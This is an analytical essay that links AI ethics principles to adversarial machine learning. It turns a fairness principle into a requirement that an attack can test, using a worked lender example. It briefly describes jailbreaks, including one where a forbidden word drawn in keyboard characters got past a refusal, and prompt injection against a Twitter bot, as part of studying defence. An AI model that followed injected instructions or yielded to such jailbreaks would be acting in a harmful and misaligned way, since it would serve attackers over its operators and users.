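# AI ethics principles and technical security against adversarial attack

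## Ethics principles and adversarial attacks

AI ethics principles are general statements of what AI systems, or the people who make and run them, owe to others, such as fair treatment or accountability for mistakes. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system err, leak information, break its rules or appear to meet a standard that it fails. Governments, companies and professional bodies have written most of the principles, while computer scientists research the attacks. The two subjects overlap when a system that is supposed to follow a principle also faces someone with a reason to attack it, as a bank's lending model or a public chatbot does.

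### The principles and where they came from

In a review titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Jobin, Ienca and Vayena of ETH Zurich collected 84 documents that set out principles or guidelines for ethical AI and sorted their contents by hand. Of these, 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18, while universities, professional associations, nonprofits and international bodies had issued most of the rest. Jobin and colleagues describe the growth in such documents as a response to public fears about lost jobs, biased decisions and malicious use, and they also report a suspicion that some companies wrote principles to keep regulation away. The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 documents, and no African or South American country had one. Part of that gap may come from the search, which covered only documents in English, German, French,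 Italian or Greek, according to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*.

The sorting produced eleven values. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (the duty not to do harm) in 60, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47, beneficence (doing good) in 41, freedom and autonomy in 34, and trust in 28. Sustainability, dignity and solidarity appeared in far fewer. No value appeared in every document. A smaller comparison from the same year, Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), found mostly the same values near the top but in a different order, with privacy and fairness in 17 guidelines each and transparency in 15, so the exact ranking probably matters little.

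The counts also overstate the agreement. Transparency can mean publishing source code, admitting a system's limits, or just disclosing that AI is in use. Jobin and colleagues found no clear answer on which principle should take priority when two conflict, or on who should enforce any of them.

The review does not count security as one of its eleven principles. It groups the term under non-maleficence, along with safety, precaution and bodily integrity, and lists "data security" under privacy. The count of 60 documents for non-maleficence is therefore a poor guide to how many of them consider attackers. The review cites six documents for concern about cyberwarfare and malicious hacking.

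*What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?* (Tuovinen and Halunen, 2024) examines how some of the best-known AI ethics documents describe security. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI places it under the prevention of harm, saying that systems and their surroundings "must be safe and secure", technically robust and not "open to malicious use". UNESCO's principle of safety and security defines safety as avoiding "unwanted harms" and security as avoiding "vulnerabilities to attack". The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, puts safety and security under human rights but adversarial attacks under awareness of misuse, where it also warns about "gaming", which means exploiting what a system has learned to get responses that its deployer never intended. UNESCO's wording separates accident from attack most clearly, and the IEEE's comes closest to what a security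 engineer would recognise. But none of these phrases specifies which attacker a system must withstand, or for how long, so an engineer could not build to them as they stand.

Some writers rank security higher. In *Towards a Privacy and Security-Aware Framework for Ethical AI*, Korobenko, Nikiforova and Sharma (2024) review 73 studies and treat privacy and security as ethics principles in their own right. But they found those studies by searching for "AI ethics" together with "privacy" or "security", so the sample cannot show how ethicists in general rank either one. Tuovinen and Halunen treat security as an enabling requirement that higher principles imply. This seems the better account, because it is hard to say what security alone entitles anyone to, apart from protection against injury, leaks or unfair decisions.

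### The main classes of attack

The usual reference for the attacks is a classification that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, offers as voluntary guidance. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) was an early draft. The newest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), came out for public comment on 9 November 2026. It sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a bulletin, NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agentic systems, which are models that take actions such as browsing the web or running code, and uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". The previous edition, which has the same title, already defines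 the basic classes of attack (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. A few black and white stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misidentify it, even though any driver would still recognise it. Attacks outside the laboratory tend to be cruder. According to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man used various wigs in 2022 to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment-benefit fraud. Researchers who examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector could not classify with confidence found 100 adversarial examples. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature.

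Poisoning attacks corrupt a model earlier, through its training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in 2016, learned from its conversations with users. Some users set out to provoke inflammatory replies, and Microsoft withdrew Tay within 24 hours.

Other attackers try to extract information from a model without changing its behaviour. Membership inference means working out from a model's answers whether a particular person's record was in its training data. It works because models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones. If the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in it reveals their diagnosis. Model extraction means copying the model itself. For example, a customer of an online prediction service can send it many queries and train a rival model on the answers. Vassilev and colleagues point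 out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker can use a close replica to prepare them at leisure.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, introduced two more classes of attack. A jailbreak is a prompting strategy that gets a model to break its own rules. In one published case, a chatbot refused a request that contained a forbidden word in plain English, then complied when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. Prompt injection places instructions in material the model reads during its task. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection because it uses "prompt injection" more broadly. The Twitter bot remoteli.io, which used a language model to answer messages, followed arbitrary instructions that strangers had put in them. This weakness is part of the design, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel and it cannot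 reliably tell them apart.

The 2025 edition lists four goals an attacker may have: disrupting a service, making it give wrong results, getting at restricted information and, with generative models, getting round the owner's restrictions on use. Ethics principles fit these goals unevenly. Privacy corresponds roughly to the third goal, but fairness has no goal of its own. An attack that makes a lending model turn down one group more often is classed with every other integrity violation, and a defender who monitors only overall accuracy could miss it. The four goals also have no obvious place for an organisation that makes its own system look fairer than it is. That is also an adversarial attack as the term is used here, but its target is the auditor or the public.

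### Safety and security, audits and red-teaming

NIST's classification excludes unintended failures, such as plain inaccuracy. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) make the same distinction in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, defining safety as the avoidance of unintended harm and security as resilience against intentional attack. They give the example of Alice sending a message to Bob. If noise on the line garbles it, Bob can detect the error with a checksum, a short number computed from the message. But an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

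A self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical system can be well guarded against data theft but still carry biases that harm patients. If a developer tests a system against an ethics principle by measuring error rates across groups on ordinary data, the results are good evidence about accidental failures but, like a checksum, poor evidence about what happens when someone deliberately chooses the inputs.

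The terms "safety" and "security" are not yet used consistently. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, for example, counts malicious use as a safety matter. Intent does not always separate the two clearly either. Lin and colleagues would class a jailbreak as a security problem because the user means to get past the filters. But the model could already produce the harmful text, and Tuovinen and Halunen observe that one can regard malicious use as part of the nature of a general-purpose tool, and the safeguards as more or less arbitrary limits on it. On that view, a jailbreak does not exploit a vulnerability.

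Red-teaming is also easy to confuse with auditing. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to make a system fail, so that its owner learns of a weakness before someone hostile does. Success proves that a weakness exists, but failure shows only that the team did not find one with the time and access it had. An audit assesses whether a system or organisation meets a stated criterion, such as a law or a company's published principle, and gives outsiders a judgment they can rely on. An auditor may use a red team's findings as evidence, but will usually want records and interviews as well. The guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed often recommend audits by internal units, customers, independent third parties or governments. On transparency, mainly data protection offices and nonprofits proposed audits, while companies mostly preferred technical solutions.

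### Three relations between security and ethics

Tuovinen and Halunen argue that security and the ethics principles are related in three ways, only one of which is that security serves the principles.

Security can be a precondition for ethics principles such as fairness. An attacker who poisons the training data of a decision system can make it biased, and a written fairness policy then protects nobody. Security is not sufficient, since a system that nobody can tamper with may still be unfair by design, but Tuovinen and Halunen suggest that it may be necessary for all the principles. This is plausible even for sustainability, because Vassilev and colleagues list a class of attack that increases the energy and time a model needs to answer, though it is harder to make the case for solidarity.

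It is less clear how often attackers do such damage. In November 2023, Tuovinen and Halunen searched six public databases for cases where someone had deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused demonstrable harm. Six cases met all their criteria, another 27 met them in part, and 8 had too little detail to judge. The six include Tay and a fraud in which criminals got past the face recognition of a Chinese local government's tax system and took $77 million. They also include a malicious file planted in software that the programming library PyTorch depends on, but this looks like an ordinary software attack, which the criteria should have excluded. Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that the harm was probably still small, but they acknowledge that victims may not disclose attacks and that the databases describe them poorly. Their search also predates the wide use of agents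 that read outside material and act on it, so it is a poor guide to how common such damage is now.

Security can also compete with a principle. Methods that explain a model's decisions serve transparency, but they also help attackers degrade the model or infer sensitive information from it. Tuovinen and Halunen see this more as a reminder to defend explained systems with particular care than as a true trade-off. The trade-off is clearer in adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked inputs so that it resists similar ones. Lin and colleagues note that this can make the model less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs. These flaws are in the model itself, so an operator cannot prevent them by using it carefully.

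The last and least familiar relation is that security can obstruct a legitimate interest. Someone who wears specially printed spectacle frames to defeat face recognition in a public square is carrying out an evasion attack. An artist who treats pictures with Nightshade, a tool that spoils them as training material for image generators, is poisoning a dataset. Both may reasonably say that they are opting out of something they never agreed to. The conflict arises because ethics guidelines treat security mainly as a duty that deployers owe to the people their systems affect, whereas deployers have traditionally used the word to mean protecting their own assets. Classifying attacks by technique does not capture this difference, since using Nightshade counts as poisoning whatever the artist's reasons.

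Applying ethics principles to a system that faces attackers raises two questions. The first is whether principles can guide defence by settling which harms matter, who should be protected and what the defender may give up to protect them, when the lists of principles leave such conflicts open. The second is whether principles survive attack, so that a system that is fair or private when tested stays so after someone tries to undo those properties. Cryptographers can often prove a scheme secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work in practice. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for monitoring and updating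 AI systems continuously. If continuous monitoring and updating is the right model, nobody can answer the second question permanently for any system.

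## Turning a principle into a requirement that an attack can test

An attack can test a principle only if the principle is stated precisely enough that a particular result would count as a failure. "Lenders should treat applicants fairly" does not specify such a result. Several published methods begin by moving from the general to the specific in stages. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for public-sector teams, moves from broad values such as respect, to principles such as fairness, to a process for governing a project. *REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, moves from principles to testable attributes, behaviours and then measurements, such as whether the system detected a specific vehicle. *Ethics Testing* (2026) turns each principle into a set of criteria, so that a test of "do no harm" covers a list of recognised harms, such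 as publishing someone's private details.

These methods produce something measurable, but a measurement does not have to involve an attacker, and none of REBAR's four levels specifies an attacker. A requirement that an attack can test needs eight parts, decided in roughly this order: principle, property, metric, threshold, threat model, attack budget, evidence and responsible person.

### From the principle to the person responsible

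The principle identifies an interest and the people who have it, such as loan applicants' interest in fair treatment. The property is what must be true of the system for that interest to be safe. Usually, more than one property is a candidate. Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, describe two conflicting definitions of fairness. Under the first, the fairest model has the lowest error rates for the largest share of individuals, while under the second, it has similar error rates across groups. A model that works badly for a small minority could do well on the first definition and fail the second.

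A metric turns the property into a number, and a threshold sets the lowest acceptable value. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (2026) recommends that each metric target one measurable aspect of a requirement. This is especially useful against attackers, because a good result on one aspect can hide an attacker's damage to another in a combined score.

The threat model and the attack budget then describe what the system must withstand. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026), for example, the models predict from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker may change six numeric fields, including age, weekly hours and capital gains, each by up to 0.3 standard deviations, but may not change categories such as occupation. This threat model is specific enough that someone could object that people cannot easily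 change their age, whereas "secure against misuse" is too vague to challenge in that way.

Evidence is whatever shows that the metric stays above the threshold under those attacks. The last step is to name someone who answers for the result and has the power to stop the system. *Developing Security Metrics* leaves out of the metric the part of a requirement that specifies whom it binds, because that part adds no information to the measurement. Sanderson and colleagues leave accountability out of their comparison partly because it is hard to quantify, whereas *The Ethics of AI Ethics* lists it among the values that are easiest to put into mathematics. Sanderson and colleagues seem closer to the truth, because an organisation can count log entries but has to name the person responsible for fixing a problem.

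### The worst-case form

With these parts in place, the requirement has a general form. Let M be the metric, t the threshold and b the attack budget. The requirement holds if

M(system under attack a) ≥ t, for every attack a that costs no more than b.

Equivalently, the lowest value of M that any attack within the attacker's resources can produce must be at least t. For a metric where lower is better, such as the share of records that leak, the highest value must be at most t.

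An ordinary test checks only the case in which the attacker does nothing. Since doing nothing is always within the attacker's budget, the worst-case score can never exceed the ordinary score. A system that passes the ordinary test will fail the worst-case test if an attack within budget can push its score below t. An attacker can often do this with little of the budget by altering only the cases closest to the decision boundary.

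In Rivas and Frank's experiments, the simpler model predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 18.95 percentage points on ordinary data and 23.85 points under the strongest attack. If the requirement were a gap below 20 points, the model would have met it on ordinary data and failed it under attack. For a small neural network, the gap rose from 18.64 to 24.22 points. These figures are averages of three runs on one dataset, so they may not carry over to other systems. The attack was designed to cause wrong predictions and widened the gap only as a side effect, so an attacker who aimed to widen it could probably widen it further.

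A robustness requirement has to limit how much an attacker can change the input. *FairQuant* (2024) gives the standard definition, in which a classifier is robust at an input if its answer stays the same for every change up to a fixed size. Without that limit, only a classifier that gives every input the same answer would qualify, and it would be useless. The principle that AI systems "must be secure" has the same problem when read without a limit.

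As with red-teaming, failing to find a successful attack does not prove that the requirement holds, and Rivas and Frank say that their own results are not certificates. They also disclose that the attacks they used in training took ten steps of 0.01 each, so the attacks could move an input by at most 0.10, although the nominal limit was 0.3. Anyone reading a claim of robustness should check how close the attack could get to the stated limit.

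Nobody can test a language model on every prompt, so a requirement usually has to allow some rate of failure. That rate means little unless the requirement also states how many attempts the attacker can make. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success.

### A worked example: the lender

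A hypothetical lender receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups in one month. Its model approves 500 from the first group and 420 from the second.

The lender measures fairness with the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of favourable decisions by the higher group's. According to *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), the ratio equals 1 when group and outcome are statistically unrelated, and 0.8 is a common minimum. This minimum matches the "four-fifths rule", which *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes as the dominant legal test for adverse impact in the United States. The lender adopts 0.8 as its own standard.

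| Part | The lender's choice (invented) |
|---|---|
| Principle | Treat loan applicants fairly |
| Property | The two groups receive approvals at similar rates |
| Metric | Disparate impact ratio over one month's decisions |
| Threshold | At least 0.8 |
| Threat model | A broker's employee who wants the lender to refuse people in the second group, so as to sell them dearer loans. The employee can edit application files before the model scores them and knows which edits lead to refusal, but cannot change the lender's record of who belongs to which group |
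| Attack budget | 20 files a month, or 1% of the total |
| Evidence | Edit logs, tests of what an edit can do, and a calculation of the worst case |
| Person responsible | The head of lending, who can suspend automated decisions |

On ordinary data the approval rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84 and the lender passes. With 20 files, the employee can do the most damage by turning 20 of the second group's approvals into refusals. That leaves 400 approvals and a ratio of exactly 0.8, which still meets the requirement. With 21 files, 399 approvals remain, the ratio is 0.798, and the lender fails.

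If random errors instead reversed 21 of the 2,000 decisions, the ratio would on average rise slightly, to about 0.843, because the second group has more refusals than approvals to reverse. A lender that tested its system only with random errors would conclude that it had little to worry about.

The employee could also turn 26 of the first group's refusals into approvals, which lowers the ratio to 420 / 526, again 0.798. This takes five more files, but nobody in the second group loses a loan, so a lender that relied on complaints to detect attacks would probably receive none.

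An attack that breaks the ratio requirement may not break one based on the equal opportunity difference, which compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay. Suppose that 500 applicants in the first group and 420 in the second would repay a loan, and that the model approves 90% of them in each group, which is 450 and 378 people. The remaining approvals go to people who would default. The difference therefore starts at zero. If the employee aims all 21 refusals at people in the second group who would have repaid, 357 of the 420 still get loans. Their approval rate falls to 85%, which is 5 points below the first group's and just within a 5-point limit. If all 21 refusals fall on people who would have defaulted, the difference stays at zero. In practice, the lender would struggle to compute this metric because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

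Neither metric can replace the other. Rivas and Frank prove that two groups can have identical approval rates while the equal opportunity difference takes any value. In the extreme case, a lender approves everyone who would repay and nobody who would default in one group, and does the reverse in the other. If half of each group would repay, both groups have a 50% approval rate. In their experiments, tightening the limit on the gap in approval rates eventually reversed which group did better on equal opportunity.

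A ratio also does not reveal harm that affects all groups equally. An attack that halved approvals in both groups, to 250 and 210, would leave the lender's ratio at 0.84. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports a similar problem without an attacker. After a fairness correction to a model that predicts defaults on business loans, the ratio between partnerships and corporations went from 0.653 to 1.042, close to parity. But predicted default rates for every type of business rose from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, while the actual rate was 5%. The lender would therefore need a second requirement, such as a minimum approval rate for applicants with sound finances.

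The budget also depends on what the attacker can change. If the employee could alter the model's training records, altering 20 of them might change no decisions or hundreds. The lender would need experiments to find out, because it could no longer calculate the effect from the approvals.

If the attacker is the lender itself, the limit that matters is the number of cases the auditor can inspect. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that must keep its decisions the same on the cases an auditor has inspected but may change all the others afterwards. They prove that the company can then widen the gap in approval rates by at least (N − B) / s, where N is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, B is the number of cases inspected, and s is the size of the larger group. For the invented lender, N is 500 refusals in the first group plus 420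 approvals in the second, or 920. If the auditor inspects 200 files, the lender can still widen the gap by 72 points, from 8 to 80, even when the auditor picks the best files to inspect. This assumes the company can change any uninspected decision. In experiments with real types of model, Verma and colleagues found smaller changes than the theory allows, but larger audits never removed the problem entirely.

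### An assurance case for the lender

People outside the lender will accept a calculation like this only if they believe its assumptions. An assurance case sets out those assumptions in a structured argument. The writer states a main claim about the system, breaks it into smaller claims that together would establish it, and attaches evidence to each. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and railways have long written safety cases of this kind for their regulators. A short assurance case for the lender might go as follows.

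The main claim is that the disparate impact ratio for the month examined stays at or above 0.8 even if a broker's employee edits files to lower it.

1. The employee can edit at most 20 files. Evidence: a limit on each account, and a red team's failure to get round it.
2. Each edit changes at most one decision. Evidence: the model stays fixed for the month and scores every file separately.
3. Changing 20 decisions cannot bring the ratio below 0.8. Evidence: the calculation above.
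4. The lender's record of who belongs to which group is correct. Evidence: a comparison of a sample of records with what applicants themselves reported.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that internal auditors base their risk analysis on the ways an organisation could fail to meet its declared principles. This is also a good way to read an assurance case, because the reader starts with the weakest claim. Only the third claim is certain. The first fails if the employee borrows a colleague's account, and the second fails if the lender retrains its model on edited files during the month.

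The fourth claim is probably the easiest to attack and, because it looks like a formality, the easiest to overlook. Suppose the employee has edited 21 files and the ratio is 0.798. Moving two refused applicants from the second group to the first in the lender's records raises the measured ratio to 0.801, although nobody else has received a loan. *Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) studies attackers who corrupt group labels in this way and proves limits on how far they can shift a fairness metric. Without such a limit, the lender's evidence depends entirely on the accuracy of its records.

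A sensible reviewer would also reject a case with no margin. If the second group had received 419 approvals, the same 20 edits would have broken the requirement. With 500 approvals in the first group, the second needs 400 plus one for every file in the budget, so withstanding 40 edits would take 440 approvals, an ordinary ratio of 0.88. The lender's engineers could reach this target by approving more people in the second group or by approving fewer in the first, which is another reason to have the second requirement.

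### Do principles guide anyone?

Critics of AI ethics could say that the principle contributed almost nothing to the requirement in this example, because the word "fairly" did not supply the ratio, the 0.8 or the 20 files. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that commitments to fairness or human dignity are "not specific enough to be action-guiding". He calls fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, meaning that people can sincerely and rationally interpret them in conflicting ways, which lead to different requirements in practice. Medicine has similar principles, but it can work out what they require through ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of difficult cases. Mittelstadt finds no proven equivalent in AI development.

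His most useful argument for this purpose is that each stage of the translation needs its own justification, because agreement on a principle does not carry over to the requirements that people derive from it. Nearly everyone may agree that lenders should be fair, but that agreement is no reason to choose a threshold of 0.8 over one of 0.9.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further, calling the principles meaningless, isolated in an industry that largely ignores ethics, and toothless. He argues that a company can define a word like "justice" to fit product features and business goals it has already chosen. Hagendorff asks whether guidelines actually affect decisions and answers "No, most often not". Much of his argument is about weak enforcement, and Munn cites an experiment in which a code of ethics made no discernible difference to developers' choices. Weak enforcement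 and noncompliance are serious problems, but a principle can be clear even if nobody enforces or follows it.

Defenders of guidelines answer the charge of vagueness by pointing out that people who disagree about how to define privacy still agree on many violations of it. They add that a guideline does not have to contain a technical design, as long as someone can determine whether a developer has met it. At least one published set attaches more than 70 requirements to its seven principles. Defenders also argue that some vagueness is useful. When two groups repay loans at different rates and predictions are imperfect, some reasonable fairness measures cannot all be satisfied at once. A principle that required the same measure everywhere would therefore be wrong for some uses, so they think guidelines should make developers choose a measure and publish the choice. Finally, they argue that principles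 shape a profession's culture, and so affect which problems its members notice.

Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, collected 121 implementations of AI principles from 14 countries. Fifty were software, checklists or methods of assessing algorithms, which they class as practical. Another 61 were guidelines, laws, standards or governance schemes, which they class as more abstract, and the other ten were training courses. So about half of the implementations still need to be translated into requirements that an attack can test.

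Munn's conclusion that principles are useless is too strong, because the audits he recommends rely on them. He proposes breaking ethics down into measurable metrics and auditing systems against those metrics, and he cites the framework in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* as a good example. That framework uses an organisation's declared principles as the objectives of the audit. Without some principle, an auditor would have no reason to measure approval rates by group.

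The same is true of the invented lender. A security team whose only task was to protect the lender's assets would look for fraud and bad debts. The employee's edits cause neither, since they make the lender refuse people. The principle of fairness makes those edits an attack worth defending against, because it sets the goal of protecting applicants' equal treatment in lending decisions. It does not specify the metric, threshold, attack budget or acceptable failure rate. Mittelstadt is right that these need separate arguments, but that is a narrower criticism than saying principles guide nobody.

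The open choices create a weakness that the defenders underrate. A lender whose ratio came out at 0.798 could pass by claiming that it had always defined fairness as equal opportunity within 5 points. Publishing the choice of metric prevents this only if the lender commits to it before seeing the results. It also helps if someone else chooses the metric. In *From AI ethics principles to practices*, which concerns defence, Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024) give the job of turning principles into criteria to an independent ethics board with members from several interested groups.

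Who sits on such a board matters because choices that look technical can decide who gets hurt. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for fighting human trafficking. The interviewees were often sincerely committed to ethical aims, but their professions and institutions shaped which concerns they acted on. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note that some features of escort advertisements used as signs of trafficking also occur in consensual sex work. Anyone who picks such a feature as a metric also decides who will be falsely suspected. Fourteen interviews in one field cannot show how common this is, but the lender faces a similar choice. People who were refused loans might well prefer a different metric from the one its managers would pick.

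Some writers would rather move away from principles altogether. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) objects that principles conflict and that relying on them neglects traditions such as utilitarian ethics and duty ethics. A utilitarian could argue for a particular threshold by weighing the harm of a wrongful refusal against the cost of a default, whereas the principle of fairness alone gives no basis for choosing one. But no ethical theory can determine the 20-file budget, which depends on who wants to attack the lender and what they can reach.

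## Deciding who counts as an attacker and which attacks to plan for

The invented lender planned for a single attacker, a broker's employee who could edit 20 files a month. A sceptical reviewer would ask why it chose that person over a fraud ring or a rival who wants to copy the model. The lender could base its answer on past attacks, on which parts of similar systems outsiders can reach, or on what experienced practitioners worry about most, but these often support different choices.

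### What the incident records show

Tuovinen and Halunen searched six databases in November 2023 and found only six cases that met all four of their criteria: a reliable report of a real event, deliberate exploitation, demonstrable harm and a weakness in an AI component. Most of the 27 partial matches were demonstrations by people who meant no harm, and another eight cases had too little detail to judge. Four of the databases collect AI incidents. The other two, a US government list of exploited software flaws and a European database of cyberattacks, yielded nothing, although Tuovinen and Halunen relied on keywords to search them.

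Two of the six cases involved content filters. In one, people slightly altered posts containing COVID-19 disinformation so that Facebook's fact-checking would miss them. In the other, people uploaded many versions of a suicide video to get it past TikTok's moderation. In these two cases and that of the chatbot Tay, the material mainly harmed the users who saw it, rather than the company that ran the system. Six cases are too few to generalise from, but they show why an operator should plan its defences around harm to users as well as its own losses.

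Tuovinen and Halunen give four possible explanations for the small number:

- Attackers may rarely exploit weaknesses in AI.
- Victims may stay silent to protect their reputations.
- Reports may exist somewhere the search did not cover, such as the internal databases of security organisations.
- The databases may contain relevant cases that the keywords missed.

They assume that all four played some part, but have no evidence of how much each contributed. Only the rarity of attacks would be a reason to spend less on defence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests a further explanation, that some victims never notice the attack. It lists model theft and manipulated inputs among the incidents that still lack clear detection methods.

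The AI Incident Database, one of the six that Tuovinen and Halunen searched, grew from about 650 incidents when they wrote to 1,366 by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But it collects alleged harms of every kind, including accidents, so its growth is weak evidence of a rise in attacks.

A larger comparison comes from OWASP, a community of software security practitioners that ranks the ten main risks for applications built on language models. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, compared the rankings of about 29 practitioners with 6,639 labelled records. Agreement measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.20 (90% interval −0.16 to 0.57), so it may be no better than chance. Practitioners ranked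 prompt injection first and misinformation thirteenth, but in the records these risks ranked twelfth and second.

Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low in the records because developers defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. If so, dropping the defence because the count is low would be a mistake. About 95% of the recorded "incidents" come from databases of software vulnerabilities, where an entry can describe a flaw that nobody has used to hurt anyone. Most would probably fail Tuovinen and Halunen's test of demonstrable harm. Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many cases of data and model poisoning their method missed, so its place in their final ranking depends only on the practitioners' votes.

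These numbers can be compared with records of cyberattacks in general. *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, mainly from open sources. Just over half were attempts to overwhelm a website or service with traffic, and 39.5% involved unauthorised access. In its summary, ENISA (2026) describes AI as a tool that criminals and state-backed groups use, and no chapter of the report is about attacks on AI systems. Such attacks may be rare, or the report's categories may hide them. For example, an attack in which someone steals a password and then poisons a training set might be counted only as unauthorised access.

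Attackers do seem to prefer ordinary methods. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an AI agent should contain. They find that such attacks are increasing but that few documented cases come from systems in real use. They also say that attackers overwhelmingly choose phishing, stolen passwords and compromised suppliers over attacks optimised against a particular model. They cite two studies for this, from 2023 and 2024, so it is weaker evidence about 2026 than it first appears. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* offers more recent support from a much smaller sample. Seven of the nine significant incidents that this EU response team handled that year began with an exploited software vulnerability.

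Someone who wants to change the lender's decisions is therefore more likely to use a colleague's password than to craft an input that fools the model. The lender's threat model should specify what an attacker can change and assume that they may use any method to change it.

### What attackers can reach

Academic papers on attacks usually assume that the attacker has certain knowledge and access. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared those assumptions with practice. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry and asked what third parties could access in their systems. About a third (32.8%) let third parties send queries and see the outputs, but nothing else. A quarter (25.1%) gave them no access. Only 6.6% said that their training data was publicly accessible.

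The mismatch is easiest to see in the number of queries. Grosse and colleagues compared their answers with 40 papers on model extraction:

| Queries | Papers whose attack needs this many | Practitioners who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.5% |
| Under 100 | 5 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
| Over 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| No limit | 0 | 15.6% |

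The other 19.1% did not answer. The attacks in most of the papers need between 100 and 100,000 queries, and few practitioners set their limit in that range. An attack that needs fewer than 100 queries could work against as many as 44% of the systems, while one that needs slightly more than 100,000 could work against about 17%. Most of those systems had no limit, and their owners could add one fairly easily.

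Papers on poisoning also assume that attackers have a lot of access. Of 16 that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 assume that the attacker can alter between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three assume more. The share of training data that comes from public sources is a rough guide to how much an outsider could alter without breaking in. In the survey, 30.3% of practitioners said that none of their training data came from public sources, and another 20.4% said that less than a tenth did.

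Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six types of attack they studied are possible in practice, but that researchers assume attackers have more access than is realistic. They also found no significant link between practitioners' knowledge of AI security and how much access their systems allowed. Whoever set a project's access rules may therefore not have had attackers in mind.

The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents were mostly in Europe and North America and described only the access they knew about, and it excluded people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Agents have since changed what "access" means. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that prompt injection lets an attacker influence an agent without controlling it directly. A count of people with permission to send queries would miss that attacker. The main figures also concern third parties,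 so they provide little evidence about people with a business relationship, such as the broker's employee.

A lender choosing which threats to plan for could begin by listing the people who would gain from a wrong decision, what each of them can change, and the easiest way for them to change it. Past cases can raise a threat's priority, but a lack of them is not a reason to drop it, especially when nobody can reliably detect the attack. Recording why a threat was excluded also helps the lender know when to reconsider. For example, a lender might exclude tampering with its training data because nobody outside can alter that data, but this reason no longer holds once it starts retraining on applications that brokers submit.

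### Whose losses count

Grosse and colleagues describe attackers and defenders as weighing costs against benefits. An attack is worthwhile if it brings in more than it costs, and a defence is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss from the attack. This is sensible for a company protecting its own assets, but it can be bad advice when other people bear the loss.

Suppose the broker's employee gets 20 creditworthy people refused in a month. The lender loses $500 of profit on each, or $10,000 in total. Each applicant pays $2,000 extra for a loan elsewhere, or $40,000 in total. If checks that would prevent this cost $20,000 a month, the lender saves money by tolerating the attack, even though the checks would prevent $50,000 in losses. The figures are invented, but any organisation that protects other people at its own expense faces the same incentive.

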